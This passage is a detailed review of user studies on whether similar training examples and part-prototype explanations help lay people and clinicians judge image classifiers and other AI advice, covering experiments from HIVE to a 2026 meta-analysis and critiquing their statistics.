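Another way to improve an example is to mark the part that matches. In 2023, Kenny and colleagues tested whether this affects how people judge a network's mistakes on ImageNet. Their 163 participants rated 24 wrong labels, plus eight right ones included to check that they were paying attention. Each photograph came with one similar training image. The researchers split the mistakes into two sets. About half the participants saw boxes around the matching parts only in the first set, and the rest saw them only in the second.

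With boxes, photographs in set B received an average rating of 1.93, compared with 1.77 for those in set A (p = .03). Kenny and colleagues take this as evidence that boxes affect judgements of some photographs. But the two sets contain different photographs, and people rated the labels in set B as more correct in general, so the difference may be unrelated to the boxes.

After seeing the data, the researchers decided to separate out seven ambiguous mistakes, which people had rated above 2 on average. For the four photographs in set B, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without them. This difference is statistically significant (p = .036) only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .07, above the usual threshold of .05.

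One of the ambiguous photographs shows a pie decorated with lemons, which the network labelled "lemon". The boxes link the lemon on the pie to the flesh of a lemon in a training photograph. They show that the network was responding to something that is in the picture, which gives a person good reason to be more generous about the label. Kenny and colleagues describe the higher ratings as better calibrated, which seems right for the pie.

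The same effect would be harmful if the boxes marked a real resemblance between two different species. In the experiment with bird photographs described earlier, boxes instead made people reject more labels, including more of the wrong ones. Boxes seem to focus attention on whatever the network matched, which can raise or lower a person's confidence depending on what is inside them.

### Whether people see the same resemblance

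All these displays rely on people being able to see roughly the same resemblance that the network measured. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether they can as part of 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited online. On average, participants rated their experience of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

Two of the networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, used prototypes to identify 200 bird species. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and chooses each branch according to whether the photograph seems to contain the prototype. Participants saw each prototype beside the matching part of the photograph and rated how similar the two looked. The researchers hid the species names so that participants would have to use the explanations.

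For ProtoTree, there was almost no relationship between people's ratings and the network's similarity scores (correlation 0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative number indicates agreement. Neither was statistically significant (p = .49 and p = .12), but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The p-values correspond to only ten data points, probably one for each of the ten prototypes in an explanation, and with so few points even quite strong agreement can fail to reach significance.

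People often accepted predictions even when they were wrong. They accepted 73% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 54% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66% and 63%, so its prototypes hardly helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps from an ordinary classifier accepted 72% of correct predictions and 67% of wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for an answer one has already been given. Some of it may also come from a habit of saying yes, which can't be ruled out because no group judged the predictions without an explanation.

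In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network's own prediction was correct, people picked it 71% of the time with Grad-CAM heatmaps, 55% with ProtoPNet prototypes and 34% with ProtoTree prototypes. Heatmaps had no such advantage when people judged one prediction at a time.

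The heatmaps succeeded because they showed which species the network favoured, not which was correct. When the network was wrong, people with Grad-CAM chose the correct species only 26% of the time. Kim and colleagues did not run this part of the test with prototypes.

ProtoTree did poorly because participants struggled to decide whether a bird contained a given prototype, not because of the tree itself. They answered 86.5% of practice questions about a simple decision tree correctly, and the researchers asked them to make only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's much longer sequence.

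After learning their scores, participants lowered their ratings of how well they understood the explanations, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5. They still valued having them, even though the explanations had left them believing more than half of the wrong predictions. On average, they said they would switch to a network without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one, such as driving.

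### Recognising a prototype and recognising a match

People might fail to see a match because the prototype is unclear, or because a clear prototype does not look like the part of the photograph the network paired with it. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested these possibilities separately in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, using six prototype networks and photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs.

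Davoodi and colleagues also criticised HIVE for using a fine rating scale, which they considered unreliable when people disagree about what each number means. They also objected to the rectangles that ProtoPNet draws around prototypes, because a rectangle can include part of the bird when the network was responding only to the background. They outlined the most active area instead, and asked people simpler questions. In one task, participants saw two prototypes and chose the one that marked an identifying part of the subject. In the other, they saw two pairs, each made up of a prototype and its match in a new photograph, and chose the pair that looked more alike. Participants could also answer "both" or "none" in either task.

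The table gives the percentage of prototypes that people found clear and the percentage of matches that they found similar.

| Network | Prototype is clear | Match looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 |

TesNet's prototypes were almost always clear, but people saw the resemblance in fewer than half of its matches. The other networks did worse, including several designed to improve on ProtoPNet. The participants had first answered seven practice questions without a mistake, so they understood what the researchers meant by similar. This study and HIVE used different questions and different ways of marking the parts, but their results agree. The gap between the networks' matches and what people see as similar is therefore unlikely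 to be just an effect of either study's method.

Despite this gap, people could predict the networks' labels very well. Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the ten prototypes with the highest scores for a photograph and asked which class the network had chosen. Participants were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet, 90% for Deformable ProtoPNet and 85% for SPARROW.

These scores do not show that participants understood the matches, because each prototype came with its class number and a percentage for the strength of the match. If seven of the ten prototypes belonged to class 12, a participant could answer "12" without looking at the pictures. The researchers had also left out photographs for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the network's decision. ProtoPool's top ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of its decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced 39%.

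A smaller study also produced a high score that required little insight into the network. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022), 15 people played a game of "Guess who?", in which they saw the prototypes for one of ten everyday classes, such as snowmobile, and guessed the class. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree.

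ProtoPNet's prototypes sometimes showed most of a snowmobile, which makes the class easy to guess. The class was harder to guess from ProtoTree's prototypes because many of those on the path to a label belong to other classes. According to Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, the prototypes on the path to "snowmobile" would almost suggest an aeroplane until the last one, which shows snow. Participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class.

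Networks may also be accurate without using the parts that people expect. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on simple computer-generated scenes in which each class had its own combination of shapes, such as a cube, a sphere and a cone. A person would expect one prototype for each shape, but for one class every prototype showed the background, and the network was still highly accurate.

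### Prototypes from an image generator

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, explain ordinary classifiers with prototypes that do not come from the training data at all. Their program uses an image generator to make pictures that strongly activate one channel of the classifier and leave the other channels as quiet as possible. It measures this with a score called purity:

purity = the channel's activation / √(sum of the squared activations of all the channels)

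where all the activations come from the position at which the channel is most active. If three channels have activations of 4, 3 and 0 at that position, the purity of the first is 4/5 = 0.8. The program also recombines the original channels into new ones that are easier to separate, then adjusts the classifier's last layer to cancel the change, so the predictions stay the same.

These prototypes are closer to feature visualisations than to past cases. A hospital could use them to explain a classifier without showing anyone its patients' scans. However, the image generator must be able to draw the subject, and its biases may affect the prototypes.

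In the user study, people saw a photograph with two sets of generated prototypes. The program had started one set from the names of classes that strongly activated the channels, and the other from randomly chosen classes. Participants picked the set that matched the photograph 73% of the time for ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%, but did less well on birds.

Borycki and colleagues compare this 73% with 57% and 59% for two earlier methods that crop prototypes from real photographs. The published p-values imply that the 73% comes from fewer than 100 answers and the 57% from several hundred, so the figures probably come from separate studies with different participants. The result shows that people can often see a connection between the photograph and the generated images, but it is much weaker evidence that they see it more easily than with prototypes cropped from real photographs.

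### Predicting when a driving program will fail

Prototypes seem to have been more useful in a study of a program that drives a simulated racing car. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, took a network that had learned to drive by trial and error and added a layer that compares the current view of the road with one prototype for each type of action, such as accelerating or braking. The layer uses these similarities to choose an action. Each prototype is a real moment from the program's earlier driving. The car drove about as well with this layer as without it.

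Fifty people took part, in two groups of 25. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 situations. The car drove safely in the ten situations from the usual track and failed in the other ten, which had new types of road and red obstacles.

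The groups gave similar ratings for the usual track. In the modified situations, people who had seen the prototypes gave lower and more accurate ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures. They also cite an earlier study in which hand-picked prototypes helped people predict both successes and failures.

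The prototypes may have helped simply by showing people what the usual track looks like. A person who has seen several pictures of plain road will notice that a red obstacle is new, and may doubt that the car can handle it. Predicting failure whenever something looked new would have been right all 20 times, since the car failed in every unfamiliar situation and succeeded in every familiar one. A few ordinary pictures of the track might have worked as well. The mention of millions of simulations may also have made the other group more confident in the car.

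Examples can still give people a useful sense that a situation is unfamiliar, even if they don't understand how the network works. In the bird and digit tasks, the wrong labels came with training images that looked very like the input. But in the driving study, the prototypes stayed the same in every situation, so an unusual road looked out of place beside them. Ford and Keane's typical Kannada digits may have helped for the same reason.

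This kind of comparison works best when the new input is very different from the training data. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on 150 bird species, then tested whether an image's distance from the network's prototypes could separate those species from images it had not learned to classify. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the distance would identify the unfamiliar one 95.8% of the time if it showed a house number, but only 69.1% of the time if it showed a bird from one of 50 other species. A warning based on this distance would probably flag a photograph of a teapot but often miss a bird of an unfamiliar species.

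## Preference surveys, use in a public product, and pooled results

In preference surveys, people often choose similar cases over other explanations by a wide margin. Similar cases do much less well when researchers measure the decisions people make with them. Most of the evidence in this section comes from text, tables and everyday products, and several of the systems explained were not neural networks.

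### Choosing between two explanations

Jeyakumar and colleagues asked 455 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, to choose between two explanations of the same prediction. They collected 4,970 choices. The predictions came from four separate networks, which classified small photographs, tweets (as positive or negative), recordings of single spoken words, and electrical traces of heartbeats.

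The similar cases came from ExMatchina, the retrieval program described earlier. The five rival methods were gradient saliency maps, Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM), LIME, SHAP and Anchor. LIME alters the input in many ways, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the prediction among the parts of the input. Anchor looks for a few parts that are enough to make the prediction almost certain.

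The table shows the percentage of times people chose each explanation when it was one of the two offered. A dash means the researchers did not use the method for that kind of input.

| Explanation | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training cases | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
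| Gradient saliency map | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |

The margins of error are between 2.5 and 5.3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the lead that examples have in three of the four columns. But each figure also depends on the other methods in the survey. Every choice has one winner and one loser, so each column averages 50%, and a method scores well if the others are hard to read. For spoken words and heartbeats, the other methods all produced coloured shading on a plot of the waveform. Grad-CAM++ and gradient maps were originally designed for images, so the researchers adapted them by treating each waveform as an image one pixel high.

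Examples did worst on tweets, where the nearest training cases could seem unrelated to the input because two equally cheerful tweets can be about different subjects. LIME coloured individual words as positive or negative, usually as a reader would expect.

### Why a preferred explanation may not be informative

Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that heatmaps lost votes when they marked something people thought irrelevant, such as the sky around an aeroplane, a silent part of a recording or the flat stretch between two heartbeats. If the network did rely on the sky, the heatmap shows a fault that users ought to know about, but it counts in the survey as a poor explanation. Three photographs of similar aeroplanes would look more sensible, but users shown them could easily miss the fault.

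The heartbeat results show the problem most clearly. The researchers checked that participants were paying attention by asking them whether each prediction was correct. For heartbeats, the researchers supplied the right answer because they did not expect ordinary people to be able to read the traces. But anyone can see that two traces look alike, and participants chose the examples 84.8% of the time. In the Kannada digit experiment, people who were also unfamiliar with the subject accepted most of the wrong labels that came with similar examples.

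Most of the predictions in the survey were probably right, because the inputs were selected at random and the networks scored between 84% and 90% on a standard measure of accuracy. An explanation that is reassuring when the network is right and misleading when it is wrong would therefore do well in the survey. Jeyakumar and colleagues say that their results show which methods appeal to people without machine-learning knowledge, but do not establish that any method is superior.

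People can also give poor ratings to the kind of example that exposes mistakes. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson report on 89 people who used a program that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. The program is a case-based reasoner rather than a neural network. It finds the most similar drinker in a set of 85 cases and predicts the same result. About half of its predictions in the study were wrong, and the researchers did not tell participants which.

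Participants saw the nearest case in one of four forms: alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in sentences, or beside the nearest case on the other side of the limit. They rated how informative and convincing each explanation was, and whether they would trust the program in future. The table raised all three ratings. Adding the case from the other side of the limit lowered all three compared with showing the nearest case alone, which surprised the researchers.

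People can reasonably find predictions less convincing when half of them are wrong. In the bird experiment described earlier, people judged labels more accurately when they saw neighbours from several species instead of one. The two tasks are very different, and two thirds of the participants in the drinking study could program, so the group was not typical of lay people. Still, a designer who relied only on ratings like these would remove the contrasting case, which may be the most useful part of the display.

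### Examples in a drawing game

QuickDraw is an online game that asks people to draw a named object while a neural network tries to recognise it. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) added two kinds of explanation to the game and studied 1,150 users in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*. Normative explanations show training drawings of the object the user was asked to draw. Comparative explanations show training drawings of other objects that resemble the user's drawing. If the network failed to recognise a drawing of an avocado, a normative explanation would show other people's avocados, and a comparative one might show pears and eggs.

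After the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinion of the system. Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised users.

Both results concern what users believed. Someone who sees a row of avocados with large stones in the middle may well have learned what kind of drawing the network classifies as an avocado, but could also feel better informed without being able to predict its next mistake. An explanation of a failure is also an odd reason to think a system more capable. Doing so would be reasonable if the user had drawn the avocado badly, but not if the drawing was good.

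Comparative examples give more information about the error because they show what the network confused the drawing with. As with the opposite case in the drinking study, this extra information did not reliably make people respond more favourably.

Unlike Merlin users, QuickDraw users also know the right answer, because they know what they meant to draw. They never have to decide whether to believe the network, so the study cannot show whether examples would help people catch a wrong answer. It does show that a public product can present examples to many ordinary users, who need no training to look at them.

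### Training text behind a chatbot's answer

In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which marks parts of a language model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and links users to the documents that contain them. This search is possible because the institute publishes the training data of its OLMo models.

This is a looser kind of case-based explanation than those described so far. The program matches words, not activations, so a match shows nothing about how the network represents the text. Like other retrieved cases, a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A user can check whether a surprising statement has a source, although the source may be wrong too.

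The developers evaluated how relevant the retrieved documents were to the answers. They did not measure whether the tool helped readers spot false statements or understand the model, so its effect on readers was unknown when it came out.

### Rules against examples

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared explanations that gave examples with explanations that gave rules, using an imaginary system that advises people with diabetes how much insulin to take. The system followed a short list of rules rather than using a neural network, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. They therefore knew exactly how the system reached its advice and could test whether people had worked it out.

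A rule-based explanation might be that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. The corresponding example-based explanation is that the lower dose proved correct on a similar past day, at 7 degrees, and a normal dose proved correct on a dissimilar one, at 31 degrees.

In the first experiment, 45 people without diabetes studied 18 situations, each with three factors such as temperature, sleep and planned exercise. They then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and picked the factor that had decided it. People who had seen rules picked the factor better than people who had seen examples or no explanation, but this is a fairly modest achievement because a rule names the factor. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice.

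People who saw rules also rated their own understanding of the system higher than people who saw no explanation did. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with the ability to predict the system's advice (−0.007) and no significant correlation with picking the right factor (0.19). This is a direct reason to distrust ratings of understanding like those in the QuickDraw study.

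The second experiment tested how 45 other people made decisions. This time the system used some wrong thresholds. For example, the correct rule called for extra insulin above 26 degrees, but the system applied it only above 31. Participants practised with feedback, then chose doses in 30 situations while seeing the system's advice, which was right two thirds of the time.

Both groups given explanations followed the advice more often than the group given none, and the effect was clearest for examples (p < .001, compared with p = .049 for rules). Their decisions were not significantly more accurate. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

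The wrong thresholds help explain this result. People can learn from an accurate explanation that the system switches at 31 degrees, but they will see the error only if they know that the correct threshold is 26. The examples may have persuaded people because each included a past occasion when the same advice had worked, whether or not it was right this time.

### Random highlights

Explanations can improve decisions for reasons unrelated to their content. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, the reanalysis introduced earlier, includes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with LIME heatmaps that highlighted important words, by 8 with two similar reviews, and by 7 with heatmaps that highlighted words at random. The classifier was a simple linear model, not a neural network.

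The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 7 to 13 points for the real heatmaps, 4 to 11 for the examples and 3 to 10 for the random highlights. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something all three displays shared. Coloured words might make people read more carefully, or any explanation might make them more willing to follow the classifier. Either would help in this task, since people are poor at spotting deceptive reviews by themselves.

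The same work gives a mathematical reason to expect explanations to help only in certain tasks. Let *R*ₓ be the best average score that an ideal reasoner could achieve by using everything in the input, and *R*₀ the best score possible from knowing only how common each answer is. The most that better use of the input can add is

Δ = *R*ₓ − *R*₀

Suppose that half of a set of reviews are deceptive, so guessing scores 50%, and that an ideal reader of the text would score 90%. Δ is then 40 percentage points. An explanation could add up to 35 points if ordinary readers already score 55%, but only 2 if they already score 88%.

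A program calculates an explanation from the input and the prediction, so the explanation gives the ideal reasoner no new information. It can help real people only by getting them to use information they had overlooked or could not interpret. A row of photographs might do that for a birder who has missed a white eyebrow, but there is little left to point out to someone judging whether a product review is positive.

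The equivalent control for case-based explanations would be to show people random or irrelevant examples. Without it, a study that finds people make better decisions with examples than with no explanation cannot show that the examples helped because they were similar.

### Past applicants and invented ones

Examples had no measurable effect in a larger recent experiment with tabular data. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications, each described by 11 features such as income and credit history. The advice came from a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees and is not a neural network either.

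One sixth of the participants had no advice, and another sixth saw the program's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The remaining four groups saw the same information with one of the following:

- the three most similar past applications, with the program's prediction for each
- a chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the application
- a rule that was almost sufficient for the prediction
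- three counterfactuals, which were altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite prediction

All participants practised on eight applications, with feedback, and then judged eight more. The program's predictions were correct for five of these eight, although participants read that it was 83% accurate overall.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Counterfactuals came closest to a significant improvement (p = .015, against a threshold of .01), although people found them harder to understand than the feature charts. The examples and the counterfactuals looked almost the same on the screen, with differences from the current application highlighted. But a counterfactual is constructed to change the prediction, whereas a similar past application may differ in ways unrelated to the prediction.

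People who saw explanations ranked them second in importance to their decisions, after the details of the application and ahead of the program's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Eleven people called the examples easy to understand or a quick way to compare applications, and 11 said that the examples lacked detail or were hard to trust fully. The program's confidence had a much clearer influence, with people following its advice more often when its confidence was high.

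### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which helps when most are too small to detect a modest effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people made decisions that had a right and a wrong answer.

The studies used different tasks and scores, so Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

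*g* = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of individual scores

with a small correction for studies with few participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.1 means an improvement of one point.

People who had AI advice with explanations did clearly better than people who had no help (*g* = 0.52), mostly because of the advice. The table shows what explanations added for people who already had advice, based on 7,706 participants. A range that includes zero means the explanations may have made no difference.

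| Explanations added to AI advice | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Heatmaps and other scores for features | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

An effect of 0.09 is tiny. If we picked one person at random from the group with explanations and one from the group without, the person with explanations would be more accurate about 52 or 53 times in 100. If explanations had no effect, it would be 50 times in 100.

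Heatmaps and other feature scores had a statistically significant benefit and examples did not, but this does not show that heatmaps are better. The interval for examples is wide and includes 0.11. With a standard deviation of 10 points, examples might lower accuracy by 1.4 points or raise it by 2.7. When Haag compared the three types directly, the difference was not significant (p = .49).

Even the overall gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear methods of assigning people to groups or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. The average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05, not significantly different from zero, in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero.

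An earlier meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions, which *Explanations are a Means to an End* cites, also found no significant improvement from explanations.

### What an average can hide

A small average effect can come from large effects in opposite directions. In the image experiments, showing people three neighbours helped them with everyday photographs and hindered them with dog breeds. The two effects almost cancel out, so averaging them would make neighbours appear to have little effect.

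The tasks in Haag's collection differ at least as much. In one experiment, people judged whether a meal contained more than a certain proportion of fat, and example photographs helped them notice the system's mistakes. In another, people decided whether to lend to borrowers, and scores for each borrower's characteristics sometimes led them to rely on wrong predictions. Haag suggests that no type of explanation is best for every task, because an explanation helps when its form suits the task.

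Some evidence suggests that this account is incomplete. Five unusual results produced most of the variation between studies, and the average without them was still only 0.10. If large gains and losses were common, much more variation should have remained after removing those five. In most of the experiments, explanations seem to make little difference to overall accuracy.

As the dog experiment showed, examples can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong labels. If half the labels are wrong, the two effects may cancel out, leaving overall accuracy unchanged even though people have become noticeably more trusting. A meta-analysis of accuracy can detect this only if it separates right advice from wrong.

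The pooled results also leave out much of the evidence on understanding. Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted what a model would do, and experiments that showed explanations only after a decision, to help people learn for next time. The analysis also doesn't separate neural networks from other programs, or photographs from tables and text. It therefore provides little evidence on whether similar photographs help lay people understand an image classifier.

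### Language models in place of participants

Researchers could test many more combinations of task and explanation if they did not have to recruit people for each one. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five earlier user studies to 14 multimodal models, which can process images and text. They compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations, since a model may be more accurate than people overall and still benefit most from the same explanation as people do.

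The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. The average across all models and studies was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

One of the five studies compared examples with saliency. People predicted whether someone had a high income, using no AI advice, advice with scores for each feature, or advice with two similar cases. The advice came from a random forest. People did best with the similar cases and worst with the feature scores. All 14 models correlated positively with this order, with an average correlation of 0.67.

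With only three conditions, a positive correlation is weak evidence. The formula reduces to

ρ = 1 − (sum of the squared differences in rank) / 4

A model that swaps first and second place has two differences of 1, which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Three of the six possible orders score 0.5 or higher, so a random order would do so half the time. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5, and four reproduced the human order. The models also learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 14 independent experiments.

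Kenny and colleagues ran a second version of this study in which the task was to identify people's occupations from short biographies. The models did so well without help that explanations could add little. This is a particular problem for research on lay people, because a model that already knows the subject is a poor substitute for people who often don't, such as Merlin users who can't tell a Marsh Wren from a House Wren.

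Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models alongside tests with people, for example to choose which explanations to include in a trial. They expect the models' rankings to be most reliable when the explanations are very different and have large effects on people. The pooled human results suggest that large effects are uncommon, at least on accuracy.

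## Tests with clinicians

In the experiments with birds and Kannada digits, most participants could not tell which differences mattered. Clinicians usually can in their own field, although few have studied machine learning. If lay people miss wrong labels mainly because they don't know the subject, similar cases should help clinicians catch them.

Clinicians already compare patients with past cases. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes how pathologists who are unsure how to grade prostate cancer in a tissue sample look for similar images in textbooks or online, ask a colleague or order more tests. They particularly want images that look like their own but have a different diagnosis, in case they have missed something. A search that returns only cases with the predicted label would leave these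 out.

### Searching past biopsies

Cai and colleagues built SMILY, a program that compares a neural network's activations to find past tissue images similar to a new one. The images help a pathologist decide on a diagnosis, but they don't explain a prediction, because SMILY doesn't make one. The network was not designed for medicine, and its measure of similarity often differed from the pathologist's. For example, it might match the surrounding tissue when the pathologist cared about the shape of a gland.

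Pathologists could therefore tell SMILY which kind of similarity they wanted. They could search with only part of the image, pick good results and search for more like them, or move a slider for a concept such as "fused glands". To make a slider, the researchers had pathologists mark which images contained the concept. A simple classifier then found the direction *v* in which the activations of these images differed from the rest. When a user sets the slider to *s*, the program replaces the query's activations *q* with

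*q*′ = *q* + *sv*

A slider moves the search towards a chosen concept. If the query image is at (0.2, 0.6), the concept's direction is (1, 0) and the slider is set to 0.5, the program searches for images near (0.7, 0.6). On a seven-point scale, pathologists rated the presence of the chosen concept in the results at 5.4 with the sliders and 2.6 without them.

Twelve pathologists then graded six prostate images each, chosen because other pathologists had disagreed about them. They used SMILY for three and an ordinary ranked list of similar images for the other three. All of them preferred SMILY. They trusted it more and rated the images they found with it as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 compared with 3.7 out of 7). Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two (p = .55), but 36 diagnoses with each are too few to detect a modest difference. Both tools showed similar images, so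 the study did not test whether similar images are better than none.

When the search returned an unexpected diagnosis, some pathologists also used the tools to check whether they had missed something, cropping out the area they suspected and searching again. But the tools could encourage confirmation bias, because a pathologist who expects grade 4 can keep adjusting a slider until grade 4 cases fill the screen. Cai and colleagues found no sign of worse decisions, though one participant worried about steering the search towards a favoured answer.

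### Examples and heatmaps for chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked seven radiology residents and a medical student to test explanations of a network that looks for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Each explanation combined examples with heatmaps. In the group's earlier work with everyday photographs, examples had helped lay people recognise correct labels, and heatmaps had helped them spot wrong ones.

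The examples came from Bayesian Teaching, which selects cases likely to lead a learner to the classifier's actual output. Each set had four training X-rays: a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a miss. The program sampled 10,000 such sets and fitted a copy of the network's final step to each one. It then chose a set whose fitted copy gave the new X-ray the same diagnosis as the full network did.

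Participants first predicted the network's diagnoses of eight X-rays, four of which it had got wrong. They predicted six correctly on average. A radiologist who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed that the network did too would have scored only four, so the participants had learned something from the explanations. Much of it may have come from the heatmap of the new X-ray, which showed the network's estimated probability of pneumothorax at each pixel. The network calculates its diagnosis from these probabilities, so a bright patch strongly suggests a positive diagnosis. Nobody made predictions without explanations, so the contribution of the examples is unknown.

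Participants then saw the network's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the network for similar images. They did this for eight X-rays with only a heatmap and eight with both a heatmap and examples. In total, they certified it for 46 of 64 correct diagnoses and 25 of 64 wrong ones. The examples made no reliable difference, although such a small study could have missed a moderate one. Everyone had also studied examples in the first part, which may have helped them with the heatmap-only X-rays.

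Participants mostly certified the network when they agreed with it. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong diagnosis, they gave agreement as a reason. They had apparently made the same mistake as the network, and the explanation had not corrected it.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a network's predictions from the effect of its explanations. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads, first alone, then with the network's estimates, and finally with its explanations too. The stages were at least a day apart.

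The network was a version of ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with parts of training images, called prototypes. It had 65 prototypes, too many to show, so the researchers removed those with little weight in each estimate. The four prototypes shown then accounted for 80% of the network's calculation on average, up from 42%.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions (p = .008) and to 14.3 with the explanations (p = .6 for the further change). The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the average clinician would have done better by always copying its predictions. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that nobody is an expert at judging age by eye. The participants therefore knew the subject but were not experts at this task.

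The p-value of .6 comes from a test that treats the two stages as if different people had taken part. A more direct comparison, using the published change for each clinician, gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Explanations could therefore still have a useful benefit.

Individual results varied widely. With explanations, six clinicians improved, by 7.1, 7.1, 5.9, 2.8, 1.1 and 0.2 days, and four got worse, by 0.4, 1.2, 4.4 and 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most had agreed with 49% of the network's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. The clinician who got worse by 4.4 days went from 97% agreement to 69%, and reported losing interest in what the algorithm thought. Since the network was usually more accurate than the clinicians, even a poor explanation would tend to reduce their errors if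 it persuaded them to follow the network. But this can't account for every case, because the other clinician who improved by 7.1 days still agreed with the network only 37% of the time.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance by how far each clinician moved towards the network's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − network's estimate)

A clinician who first says 200 days, sees an estimate of 220 and settles on 210 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, but neither this difference nor the change in trust was significant. Confidence rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, perhaps just because the clinicians were doing the task for the third time.

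Several comments suggest that knowing the anatomy did not make the network's comparisons easier to follow. One clinician said that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, and often seemed unrelated to the image. Another could not understand why some prototypes came from fetuses of completely different ages. Such matches could look like mistakes even when they were part of the calculation, because the researchers had allowed each prototype to count towards several ages.

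Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved (correlation −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error, p = .014). Nothing the researchers asked beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, but with ten people the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. Nobody repeated a stage, so it is unclear whether the same clinicians would benefit again.

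### Five levels of evaluation

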